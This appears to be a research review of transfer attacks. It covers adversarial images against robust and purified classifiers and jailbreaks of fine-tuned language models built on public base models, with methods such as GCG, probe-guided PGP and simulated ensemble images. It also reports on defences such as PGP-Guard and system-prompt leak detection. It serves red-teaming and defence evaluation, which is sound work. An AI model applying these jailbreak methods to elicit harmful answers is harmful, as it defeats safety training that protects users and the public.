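| Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% |
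| Robust Swin-B | 7.0% |
| Robust ViT-B | 7.4% |
| The target itself | 32.2% |

Attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled its robust counterpart on two photographs. In the other direction, the robust network's attacks fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Six newer attacks, designed to transfer better than PGD, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time from ordinary to robust and 6.4% from robust to ordinary.

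Robust surrogates with entirely different architectures did 6 to 7 points better against the robust target than the ordinary ResNet-50, so sharing defence training helped more here than sharing an architecture. The comparison did not include a second robust ResNet-50, which would have shared both. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a surrogate that shared both with its target was by far the best.

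Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that answers questions about pictures. They changed only the vision component and kept the language model fixed. Attacks built with CLIP, an ordinary vision component, fooled systems with robust components at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks built with one robust component fooled systems with a different robust component 6.0% to 11.8% of the time.

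### Dividing by white-box success

A 7% success rate looks harmless, but even an attacker with the robust ResNet-50's weights succeeded only 32.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore also report

normalised success = transfer success rate / white-box success rate on the same target

For the robust ViT-B surrogate, normalised success is 7.4/32.2, or 23%. Across all 12 pairings of the four robust classifiers, success averages 5.8% and normalised success about 18%. PGD from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three ordinary targets 2.8% of the time. If white-box attacks nearly always succeed on those targets, as they do on an ordinary ResNet-50, normalised success is only about 3%. The robust models therefore share much more of their remaining weakness than the raw rates suggest.

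Normalising helps compare targets that differ in robustness, but it can't change which surrogate is best against a single target, because both success rates have the same denominator.

Normalised success, which divides an attack's transfer success by its white-box success, can mislead when the white-box attack is weak. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, succeeded 6.8% to 8.8% of the time against the robust ResNet-50 when the surrogates were other robust designs, much like PGD. But OPS succeeded only 13.4% of the time as a white-box attack, so its normalised success is 51% to 66%. Most of the increase over PGD comes from this smaller denominator, so it doesn't mean the surrogates revealed two or three times as much about the target. In one test of the picture-question system at 16/255, normalised success exceeded 100% because an attack made on another component did slightly better than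 one made on the target itself. An evaluator should divide by the success of the strongest white-box attack available and always report the raw rates too.

### Defences that clean the image

Some defences try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Simple ones blur or compress the image. Diffusion-based ones add noise and then use an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

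Wang and colleagues attacked eight such defences using one surrogate, a fast diffusion-based cleaner called DDIM. They ran PGD through the cleaner and classifier together, averaging the gradient over five runs to allow for the cleaner's randomness. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average across the eight defences (80.4% if the undefended classifier is included). Ordinary PGD, which ignored the cleaning step, succeeded about 16% of the time against them.

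This is strong evidence that cleaning methods share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider's attack would succeed. The surrogate and every target used the same ResNet-50 to classify the cleaned image, so the attacker had white-box access to half of the system. Wang and colleagues shared the classifier to isolate the cleaning step. They point out that the shared classifier can't fully explain the results, because attacks built using simple filters mostly failed against diffusion-based cleaners.

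We can estimate how much the type of cleaner mattered with the method from the architecture comparison. Against an averaging filter, a surrogate with a Gaussian filter had a success rate 5.6 points higher than one with DDIM (99.8% to 94.2%). Against DiffPure, which is diffusion-based like DDIM, the DDIM surrogate's success rate was 55.8 points higher (63.6% to 7.8%). The average of the two gaps suggests that sharing the target's type of cleaner added about 31 points, since averaging cancels any fixed difference in strength between the surrogates. The real figure could be higher, because success rates near 100% against the averaging filter limited the first gap.

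The result also suggests a weakness in switching randomly between cleaning methods so that attackers can't predict which one will be used. If one perturbation survives most of the methods, switching adds little protection.

### Does a large limit exaggerate transfer?

Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks at 16/255 often succeed by damaging the picture. Tightening the limit to 4/255 cut their best attack's average success from 71.9% to 14.3%. They support the suspicion with targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target gives a wrong answer chosen in advance, a result that general damage would rarely produce. At 16/255, the best targeted attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 11.7% success, and the other six averaged 1.6% or less.

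But better surrogates make targeted attacks work at the same limit. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) gave some ResNet-50 surrogates a small amount of adversarial training. Targeted attacks built on these surrogates succeeded 72.6% of the time on average against eight convolutional networks at 16/255, which damage to the pictures can't plausibly explain. A large limit makes untargeted results hard to interpret, but it can reveal shared weaknesses too slight to matter at 4/255.

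### Matching the target's defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) report that attackers usually do better when the surrogate and target are either both defended or both undefended. They ran nine attacks on a collection of 181 models, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the average number of percentage points the attacks added to the target's error rate. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness in each collection.

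| Target | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates can seriously understate the risk to a defended model. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.6 points to the defended models' error rate, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.2.

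Two of the weakest attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet models with an undefended surrogate, but they barely worked with either kind of surrogate. LGV, another exception, added 89.5 points against undefended targets from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, almost as many as from an undefended one. LGV retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this destroys the surrogate's robustness, which would make it effectively undefended.

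The surrogates also differed in more than their defences. For undefended surrogates, the researchers used either a default set or the models that each attack's designers had chosen. Many of these came from the same public collections as the targets, so similar architectures may explain some of their large advantage against undefended targets.

### What secrecy is worth

If matching helps an attacker, a developer might want to hide whether a model has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the developer picks a model and the attacker picks a surrogate. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, the target's average error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

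| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the developer announces that the model has a defence, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the developer keeps quiet, they can also choose between the models at random. Let q be the probability of using the undefended one. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

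58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, which is only 0.34 points better for the developer. The attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time anyway.

Across the nine attacks and two datasets, announcing the defence left the developer worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the developer lost 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

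Even these small gains come from randomising, not from keeping the policy secret. The developer could publish the 21.5% probability and still hold the attacker to 36.07%, as long as the attacker couldn't tell which model would handle a particular image.

The game also shows why the effect of a leak can be much larger than the value of keeping the defence secret. Against a defended target, an attacker gains 6.40 points by switching from an undefended to a defended surrogate. An attacker who would otherwise have used an undefended surrogate gains all 6.40 points by learning about the defence, while one who had already planned for both possibilities gains almost nothing.

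### Why slightly robust surrogates do well

The best surrogate doesn't always match the target's defence status. Springer and colleagues varied the amount of adversarial training in their ResNet-50 surrogates, measured by the total length of the perturbations each surrogate was trained to resist. A length of 0.1 is tiny, because an attack with a limit of 16/255 on a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels can reach a length of about 24. The table gives targeted success rates at that limit against ordinary models.

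| Length used in surrogate's training | Eight convolutional networks | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The best amount of adversarial training for the surrogate depended on the target. Success against convolutional networks peaked around 0.1, while attacks on the transformer and CLIP worked better with the more robust surrogate. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, so it didn't share the surrogate's set of labels. Against targets with much stronger adversarial training, success kept increasing as the surrogate became more robust.

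Zhang and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient agreement. Near an input where the loss is at a minimum, adversarial training adds a penalty of roughly

½ · σ · r²

where σ is the sharpest curvature of the loss and r is the length of the training perturbations. The penalty favours a smoother loss surface, which tends to help attacks transfer. But gradient agreement with ordinary targets falls as r increases. At first the surrogate gets smoother quickly and loses little agreement. Later there is hardly any smoothness left to gain, and agreement keeps falling.

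If that is right, other ways of making a surrogate smoother should also work, and they often work better. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, lightly robust surrogates averaged 57.0%, barely above the 55.2% for ordinary ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, reached 75.9% without adversarial training. Adding a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to the input raised this to 81.0%.

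Slightly robust surrogates have since become a standard tool for targeted attacks, according to *Everywhere Attack* (2025), but the choice of attack still matters. With the same slightly robust ResNet-18 as the surrogate, that paper's new attack raised targeted success against a Swin transformer from 13.1% to 25.7%.

### Fitting the results together

The perturbation limit probably explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. At 16/255, Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates usually beat ordinary ones, even against ordinary targets. Wang and colleagues' results at that limit are consistent with this. PGD examples made on a robust Swin-B fooled an ordinary ConvNeXt-B 68.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for those made on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, however, Fenaux and colleagues found that undefended surrogates were much better against undefended targets.

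This is probably because robust models rely on features, such as an animal's shape, that take a bigger change to disguise. When the limit on changes is small, an attacker can do more damage through fragile patterns, as long as the target relies on them too. Zhang and colleagues' results on ten ImageNet classes are consistent with this. Light adversarial training of the surrogate raised the average attack success rate against ordinary targets by 5 percentage points at a limit of 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and 38 at 16/255.

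Fenaux and colleagues also found that, among defended surrogates, the degree of robustness made little consistent difference. Across ten CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between robustness and attack success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. All the targets were defended, and the surrogates came from a collection of published defences. The result is therefore compatible with slightly robust surrogates working best against ordinary targets.

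To test whether shared defence training gives an attacker extra information, an evaluator should attack the target using ordinary, slightly robust and strongly robust surrogates with the same architecture and training data, at both a small and a large perturbation limit. A fourth surrogate, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, is also useful. If it does as well as the robust surrogates, their advantage probably comes from smoothness, which an attacker can get without knowing anything about the target's defence.

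## Surrogates that share weights with the target

Most of the surrogates discussed so far were trained separately from the target, starting from random weights. But many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model (the base) on their own data and keeping the result private. An attacker can download the same base and use it as a surrogate whose weights differ from the target's only by the changes from fine-tuning.

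The toy cat classifier, with its weights of +0.01 and −0.01, shows why shared weights could help an attacker. If a company fine-tunes it and no weight moves by more than 0.002, every weight keeps its sign. An attacker who copies the signs from the base model then brightens and darkens exactly the pixels that a white-box attacker would.

Fine-tuning also changes the internal representations of real models little. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 language model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 related models. When two of these models read the same text, the cosine similarity between their internal representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on internal representations mostly fail to transfer between independently developed models, but they consistently transferred among these 13.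 An outsider can't use such an attack on a private model without access to its internal representations, but the result suggests that related models also respond similarly to ordinary text.

### Jailbreaks built on the base

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They made 40 targets by fine-tuning eight public chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separately on five datasets. Two datasets contained general instructions, two contained coding tasks and one contained school mathematics. The attacker knew each target's base model but could not query the targets or see their fine-tuning data. Knowing the base is a realistic assumption because companies often advertise it.

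The standard attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the surrogate's gradients to find replacement tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. The table gives average success rates over the five descendants of each base. The last column is for GCG prompts built on a pair of models, discussed below.

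| Target's base | White-box access to the target | Built on the target's base | Built on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

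For Llama-2-7B, attacks built on the base model succeeded about half as often as attacks built on the target itself. Averaged over all eight base models, the success rate was 21.9% for attacks built on the base and 49.8% for attacks built on the target.

Tan and colleagues built prompts on each base model and tested them on the descendants of the others. They report that prompts built on a target's own base consistently transferred better than prompts built on unrelated bases.

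The scoring complicates this comparison because a prompt counts as a success only if it jailbreaks both the surrogate and the target. GCG jailbroke Llama-2-13B on only 24% of requests, so prompts built on that model could score at most 24% against any target, compared with 72% for prompts built on Baichuan2. If the unrelated surrogate is hard to attack, this rule can exaggerate how much extra information a same-family surrogate gives the attacker.

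The descendants of Llama-2-13B are the most convincing case. Their own base had the lowest ceiling of the eight, which put it at a disadvantage under the scoring rule, yet it still scored highest. To estimate an outsider's chances, an evaluator should count every prompt that works on the target, whether or not it worked on the surrogate.

### A pair that included the target's base

One result in the table seems to contradict this. Tan and colleagues list the pair among the methods that need no knowledge of the base model, but it succeeded 40.2% of the time against Llama-2-7B's descendants, compared with 24.4% for prompts built on the base model alone.

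But one surrogate in the pair is Llama-2-7B chat, the base model of those targets. The other is Vicuna-7B, which is a fine-tuned Llama 2, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*. Both surrogates are therefore related to the targets. The result suggests that two related surrogates work better than one, probably because a prompt that has to work on both can't depend on the quirks of either.

Against the other seven groups of targets, the pair shares no weights with the target, so it can serve as the unrelated surrogate. Prompts built on the pair succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 21.5% for prompts built on the target's own base. The leak is therefore about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21 if we treat the seven bases as a random sample. The target's own base did better in every group except DeepSeek, where the pair did slightly better.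 The comparison is imperfect because a prompt built on two models has to satisfy both, but it uses the same kind of attack throughout.

### Using what the descendants have in common

About half of the GCG prompts that jailbroke Llama-2-7B stopped working after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues asked whether the base's activations could reveal in advance which prompts would survive. They fine-tuned several copies of the base, tried each prompt on every copy and recorded whether it worked. They then fed the prompts to the unmodified base and recorded its activations, h, at each layer. A simple classifier, or probe, learned weights w and a constant b for each layer, and predicted that a prompt would transfer if

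w · h + b > 0

The probes were tested on a fine-tuned copy not used to train them. For Llama-2-7B, accuracy was about 75% or higher from roughly layer 15 onwards. It stayed high even when the held-out copy was fine-tuned for mathematics and the copies used to train the probes were fine-tuned for instruction following or coding.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test prompts transferred. About 24% of GCG prompts worked on both Llama-2-7B and a descendant, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right 76% of the time on an unbalanced sample, but half the time on a test set with equal numbers of prompts that did and didn't transfer. Tan and colleagues say they balanced the test set for a companion probe, which detects whether a prompt works on the base model, but they don't say whether they did so for this one.

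Using the probes in an attack gives better evidence. Probe-guided projection (PGP) searches for prompts that jailbreak the base model and also affect its activations the way surviving prompts tend to. With more weight on the second goal, success against one descendant of Llama-2-7B rose from 56% to 66%. However, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Attacks guided by two probes that were more flexible and more accurate than the standard one succeeded only 2% or 3% of the time.

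PGP succeeded 69.6% of the time against Llama-2-7B's descendants and 75.9% on average across all eight base models. In a sample of 50 successes, human reviewers found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vaguer content in the other 13.

An attack built on the base beat the 47.4% success rate of GCG with white-box access, even though the base can't reveal more about the target than the target's own weights do. The two attacks are different, and GCG doesn't make full use of white-box access. Against DeepSeek's descendants, another white-box attack, AutoDAN, succeeded every time, while PGP succeeded 89.0% of the time.

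Roughly half of PGP's 45-point gain over GCG came from attacking the base model more successfully, and the other half from finding prompts that survive fine-tuning. GCG jailbroke the base, Llama-2-7B, on 45% of requests, and 54% of those successes carried over to the descendants. PGP jailbroke the base on 87%, and 80% carried over. If PGP's prompts had carried over only as often as GCG's, we would expect a success rate on the descendants of about 0.87 × 54%, or 47%, which is about halfway between the two methods' actual rates.

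The attacker needed to know little about the target beyond its base model. Against a descendant of Llama-2-7B, PGP succeeded 59% of the time when it learned from one fine-tuned copy of the base and 67% when it learned from three. When the target was fine-tuned for coding, including a coding model among the attacker's copies didn't help, as PGP succeeded 72% of the time with it and 76% without it.

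Tan and colleagues built PGP prompts on one base model and tried them on descendants of another, and many combinations succeeded more than 60% of the time. Prompts built on the right base succeeded between 62% and 83% of the time on the same targets, so knowing the base added at most about 23 percentage points in those combinations. Prompts built on Llama-2-13B did much worse on other bases' descendants, averaging about 37%. A company that hides its base therefore makes the attacker's job harder, but an attacker who guesses wrong may still succeed often.

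### Inherited weakness or new weakness?

Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to attack in general, which an evaluator could mistake for inheritance. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several datasets and attacked the resulting models. GCG succeeded 13.8% of the time against the original model, 15.0% to 18.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary or specialist material, and 35.0% to 56.3% after fine-tuning on harmful material. The smaller increases may be noise. All the percentages are multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 test prompts, so a 5-point increase would be only four prompts.

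General weakening from fine-tuning explains little of the transfer in *One Leak Away*. GCG, a white-box attack, succeeded 48.0% of the time on the eight base models and 49.8% on the 40 targets fine-tuned from them. If fine-tuning had weakened the targets, the gap should have been larger.

*Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text, on 205,000 general question-and-answer examples. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 0.4% to 45.4%. Adversarial images made on the base model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, raised it to 91.0%, but only 3.5% of answers began with the phrase the attack was designed to produce. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success would therefore have greatly overestimated how well the attack itself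 transferred.

### Images are more fragile than text

A typical vision-language model has a vision component, a language model and a small connector that passes information from one to the other. To see which parts matter, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned different combinations of them on 3,927 examples designed to improve the model's reasoning about safety. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 520 harmful requests, using images made with the base model. The table gives success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model.

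| Parts changed by fine-tuning | Ordinary adversarial image | Simulated ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base itself) | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 43.1% | 93.1% |
| Language model and connector | 46.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and vision component | 0.0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 86.5% |

The ordinary images kept some of their effect as long as the vision component stayed the same, but failed every time once fine-tuning changed it. The perturbations had no size limit, so the failures can't be explained by perturbations that were too small.

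To account for fine-tuning, the simulated ensemble attack builds its image against many copies of the base model, each with small random changes to its vision components, so the image can't depend on the exact weights. It also adds an instruction telling the model how to begin its answer. Against the fully fine-tuned model, the instruction alone succeeded 1.9% of the time, and adding an ordinary adversarial image made no difference. An image built with the random changes succeeded 17.7% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% with it, so most of the attack's success depended on combining the two.

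The success measure checks only how an answer begins and whether it contains refusal words, so it could count harmless answers as successes. But a separate test used the images without the instruction and measured how often the model wrote toxic continuations of a text. The rate rose from 15.1% to 58.2% with the new attack and fell to 8.2% with ordinary adversarial images.

All these surrogates were the target's own base model, so the experiment doesn't measure a leak. Wang and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same product line. If so, a surrogate that shares only the target's brand name is much less useful to an attacker than one that shares its weights.

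*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of more than 40 models, suggested that image jailbreaks were even less transferable. Images built to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had almost no effect on others, including models that used the same vision component or language model. Building one image against eight different models at once didn't improve transfer.

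The researchers then looked at models that started from identical weights in all three parts. They scored each answer by how harmful and useful it was, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%.

- If the target had learned from the same data plus extra datasets, the attack raised its score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.
- If the target was a later version of the attacked model, transfer faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
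- If developers had trained the target's connector by itself before training it with the language model, the attack didn't transfer at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the connector is decisive, because training it separately gives the main training a different starting point. Gupta and colleagues found two results that support this. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations of the same pictures just after the connector, and attacks that bypassed the connector did transfer. In the Qwen2-VL experiment, however, fine-tuning the connector did not weaken the attack further, probably because fine-tuning started from the base model's trained connector and changed it only a little.

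Attacking several closely related models also helped with images. An image that Schaeffer and colleagues built against eight near-copies of the target worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, except when the target's connector had been trained separately. An outsider would rarely find eight such models ready-made, but the simulated ensemble attack produced similar variety from one public base model.

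Text jailbreaks may survive fine-tuning better than image jailbreaks because the attacker has far fewer options. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities. For the images in the 2024 study, the number of possibilities has nearly two million digits, so a search could easily find an image that exploited peculiarities of a single model. This explanation is a conjecture by Schaeffer and colleagues, but it fits their finding that jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

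### Rearranging the base before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence, PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly reorders units inside the base model and multiplies some weights while dividing others to compensate. These changes leave the base's outputs unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the modified model as usual.

Across the eight bases, the defence cut PGP's average success rate from 75.9% to 26.1%. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 69.6% to 18.2%. The best existing defence tested, which disrupts internal states linked to harmful answers, left the average at 58.6%. A filter for unnatural-looking text stopped none of the attacks, because PGP's prompts read like normal language.

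The defence appears to do little harm to performance. Accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% in one coding test and from 100% to 96.1% in another. Code with valid syntax can still be wrong, so it would be useful to know how often the programs worked.

It is less clear why the defence works. Tan and colleagues argue that the rearranged model represents its inputs differently, so weaknesses found in the public base no longer apply. But before fine-tuning, any prompt that jailbreaks one model must jailbreak the other, as in the earlier proof about networks with different internals. The defence therefore offers no protection from text attacks at that stage, and any benefit must come from fine-tuning leading to a different model.

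Reordering units shouldn't cause that. Standard training methods treat a unit the same way regardless of its position, so apart from rounding and other small numerical differences, fine-tuning should produce the same model with its units in a different order. Rescaling can change the result of fine-tuning because it changes how much a training step affects the output. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights. The output is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. If a training step adds 0.01 to each weight, the output becomes 1.02 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

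If this explanation is right, the protection comes from rescaling, and a developer might get a similar benefit just by fine-tuning in a way that changes the model more. Tan and colleagues don't test the two kinds of rearrangement separately. A developer considering the defence should test each one separately and check that the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests under other attacks.

The researchers tested an attacker who knows about the defence and guesses the secret rearrangement. Each guess involved rearranging the base at random and fine-tuning a surrogate from it, which took about 12 GPU hours. The best of ten guesses averaged 29.9% across three bases, compared with 25.3% for PGP without guessing. But the researchers didn't try building one prompt against many randomly rearranged surrogates at once. Ordinary adversarial images also looked harmless after full fine-tuning until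 an attack was designed to account for the change, so an evaluator should run the many-surrogate test before relying on the defence.

### Heavier post-training

*One Leak Away* fine-tuned its models lightly, with a single pass each through 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate. This took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model. The base models were chat models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so the targets inherited that safety training.

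Tan and colleagues tested one heavier procedure, further training the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning and using a separate model to score their answers. This lowered PGP's average success rate only from 75.1% to 66.9%. But the training penalised models for moving far from their starting point, so it may have preserved more of the base model than a company's full post-training would.

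PGP also succeeded 52% to 64% of the time against descendants of two 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers created these descendants by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning at that size might give a different result.

None of these experiments covers a company that takes a base model, continues training it on a lot of text and then does its own safety training. Inheritance probably weakens as training continues, as it did for the image jailbreaks, but the text experiments don't show how quickly. A developer can measure this by saving copies of the model throughout post-training and trying the same prompts, built on the base model, against each copy. The developer would also need to test prompts built on an unrelated model, because a falling success rate could also mean that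 the target is becoming harder to attack from any surrogate.

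## Sibling language models and surrogates trained to copy the target

An attacker who doesn't know which base model a target came from may still know its model family. Meta, Google and Alibaba each offer language models under one name (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), in many sizes and several generations. How two models with the same name are related can be unclear. A Llama with 1 billion parameters can't simply inherit the weights of one with 70 billion, but the two may have been trained on the same data, or the small one may have been trained to imitate the large one.

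In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured how similar models are, regardless of family, and checked whether the same jailbreaks work on similar models. They used 20 public models (seven Llamas, seven Gemmas and six Qwens) with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

### Comparing models by their neighbours

Models of different sizes represent a prompt as lists of numbers of different lengths, so we can't compare the numbers directly. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each one at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations. They then compared two models' lists, adding up the counts over all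 the prompts:

similarity = entries on both lists / entries on at least one list

Suppose two models each list 100 neighbouring prompts for a given prompt, and 50 appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 150 different prompts, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random lists would share about one prompt, for a similarity of 0.005. A similarity of 0.5 requires about 67 shared prompts, and few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

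The measure also handles the case in Gupta and colleagues' proof, where two networks behave identically but one stores its information in a rotated form. Rotation doesn't change the distances between prompts, so the neighbour lists stay the same and the two networks score a perfect 1.

But calculating this similarity requires both models' internal representations, which an outsider can't get from a closed target. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares models by their behaviour instead. It covers 79 models from 24 providers and uses test results from some models to predict how susceptible others are to jailbreaks. A reviewer without access to the weights might find that approach more practical.

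### Which jailbreaks carry over

Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully useful). A prompt's strength on the first model is the average score of its ten answers. The prompt succeeds on the second model if its best answer there scores at least 0.5.

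They then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that jailbreaks the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. They calculated this for all 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions.

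Very similar models never had a low ranking score, but some dissimilar models had a high one. A developer who finds a public model very similar to their own should therefore expect jailbreaks to carry over, but can't rule this out if they find no such model.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The full set of 380 ordered pairs also contains only 190 distinct results, because the similarity and the averaged ranking score are the same in either direction.

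A ranking score measures how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it jailbreaks the target, not how often attacks succeed. If 5,000 of the prompts jailbreak one target and only 50 jailbreak another, both targets get a perfect score as long as the successful prompts are the strongest ones on the surrogate. This part of the study also used a fixed collection of prompts, so it shows whether two models share weaknesses, but not how much an attacker gains by optimising a prompt on one of them.

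Taking the best of ten answers also favors the attacker. A prompt that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. An evaluator who collects one answer per prompt will miss many weaknesses, but reporting only the best of ten will overstate what an attacker can do with a single try.

The choice of harmful requests also affects transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language* (2025) studied the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Requests that produced less of this pattern were easier to jailbreak, and their jailbreaks transferred more often. If an evaluator tests the related surrogate on easier requests than the unrelated one, the difference in transfer could be mistaken for extra information from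 the shared model family.

### Does the family name add anything?

Angell and colleagues do not report transfer separately for same-family and cross-family pairs, in either the main text or the appendices. In a recorded talk on the work, Angell (2026) showed the pairs coloured by family. Models from different families were less similar, which Angell found unsurprising because models in one family may share training data or learn from one another. Family and similarity therefore overlap, and either could account for the correlation. Angell called the correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else.

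The study's data could help separate the effect of family from that of similarity. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 share a family name and 133 don't. If similarity still predicts transfer among the 133, family can't be the whole explanation. If pairs with the same similarity transfer better when they share a family name, the name provides information beyond similarity.

An audience member at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond to harmful ones very differently. Angell replied that finding a correlation with harmless prompts is more impressive because they are a weaker basis for measuring similarity, but accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that two models with a high similarity score are equally safe.

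### Siblings from different generations

Better figures on model families come from research on a different attack, in which attackers try to make a chat product's model reveal its hidden instructions, called a system prompt. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LeakGauge, a detector for such attempts. LeakGauge adds a sentence to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. Attacks and ordinary requests produce different patterns of probabilities, which a very small probe converts into a risk score.

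The researchers trained a probe on one model and used it on others without retraining. They report the same kind of ranking score as before, here the probability that the probe rates an attack as riskier than an ordinary request. This tests a detector rather than a surrogate attack. But a probe can only work on a second model if both models respond to attacks in similar ways, so the results give some idea of what siblings have in common.

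Zhang and colleagues highlight pairs from the same family, which scored 0.87 to 0.97, and conclude that models within a family respond more alike. Their full results cover 14 models and include siblings from different generations, such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Averaging those results gives a different picture:

| Relation between the two models | Combinations | Average ranking score | Average without Qwen3-30B |
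|---|---|---|---|
| Same name, same generation | 18 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Same name, different generation | 32 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Different names | 120 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A probe from a model with the target's family name worked better than one from an unrelated model only when it and the target also belonged to the same generation. Qwen3-30B accounts for some of the low scores, because hardly any probe from another model worked on it, but leaving it out doesn't change the order.

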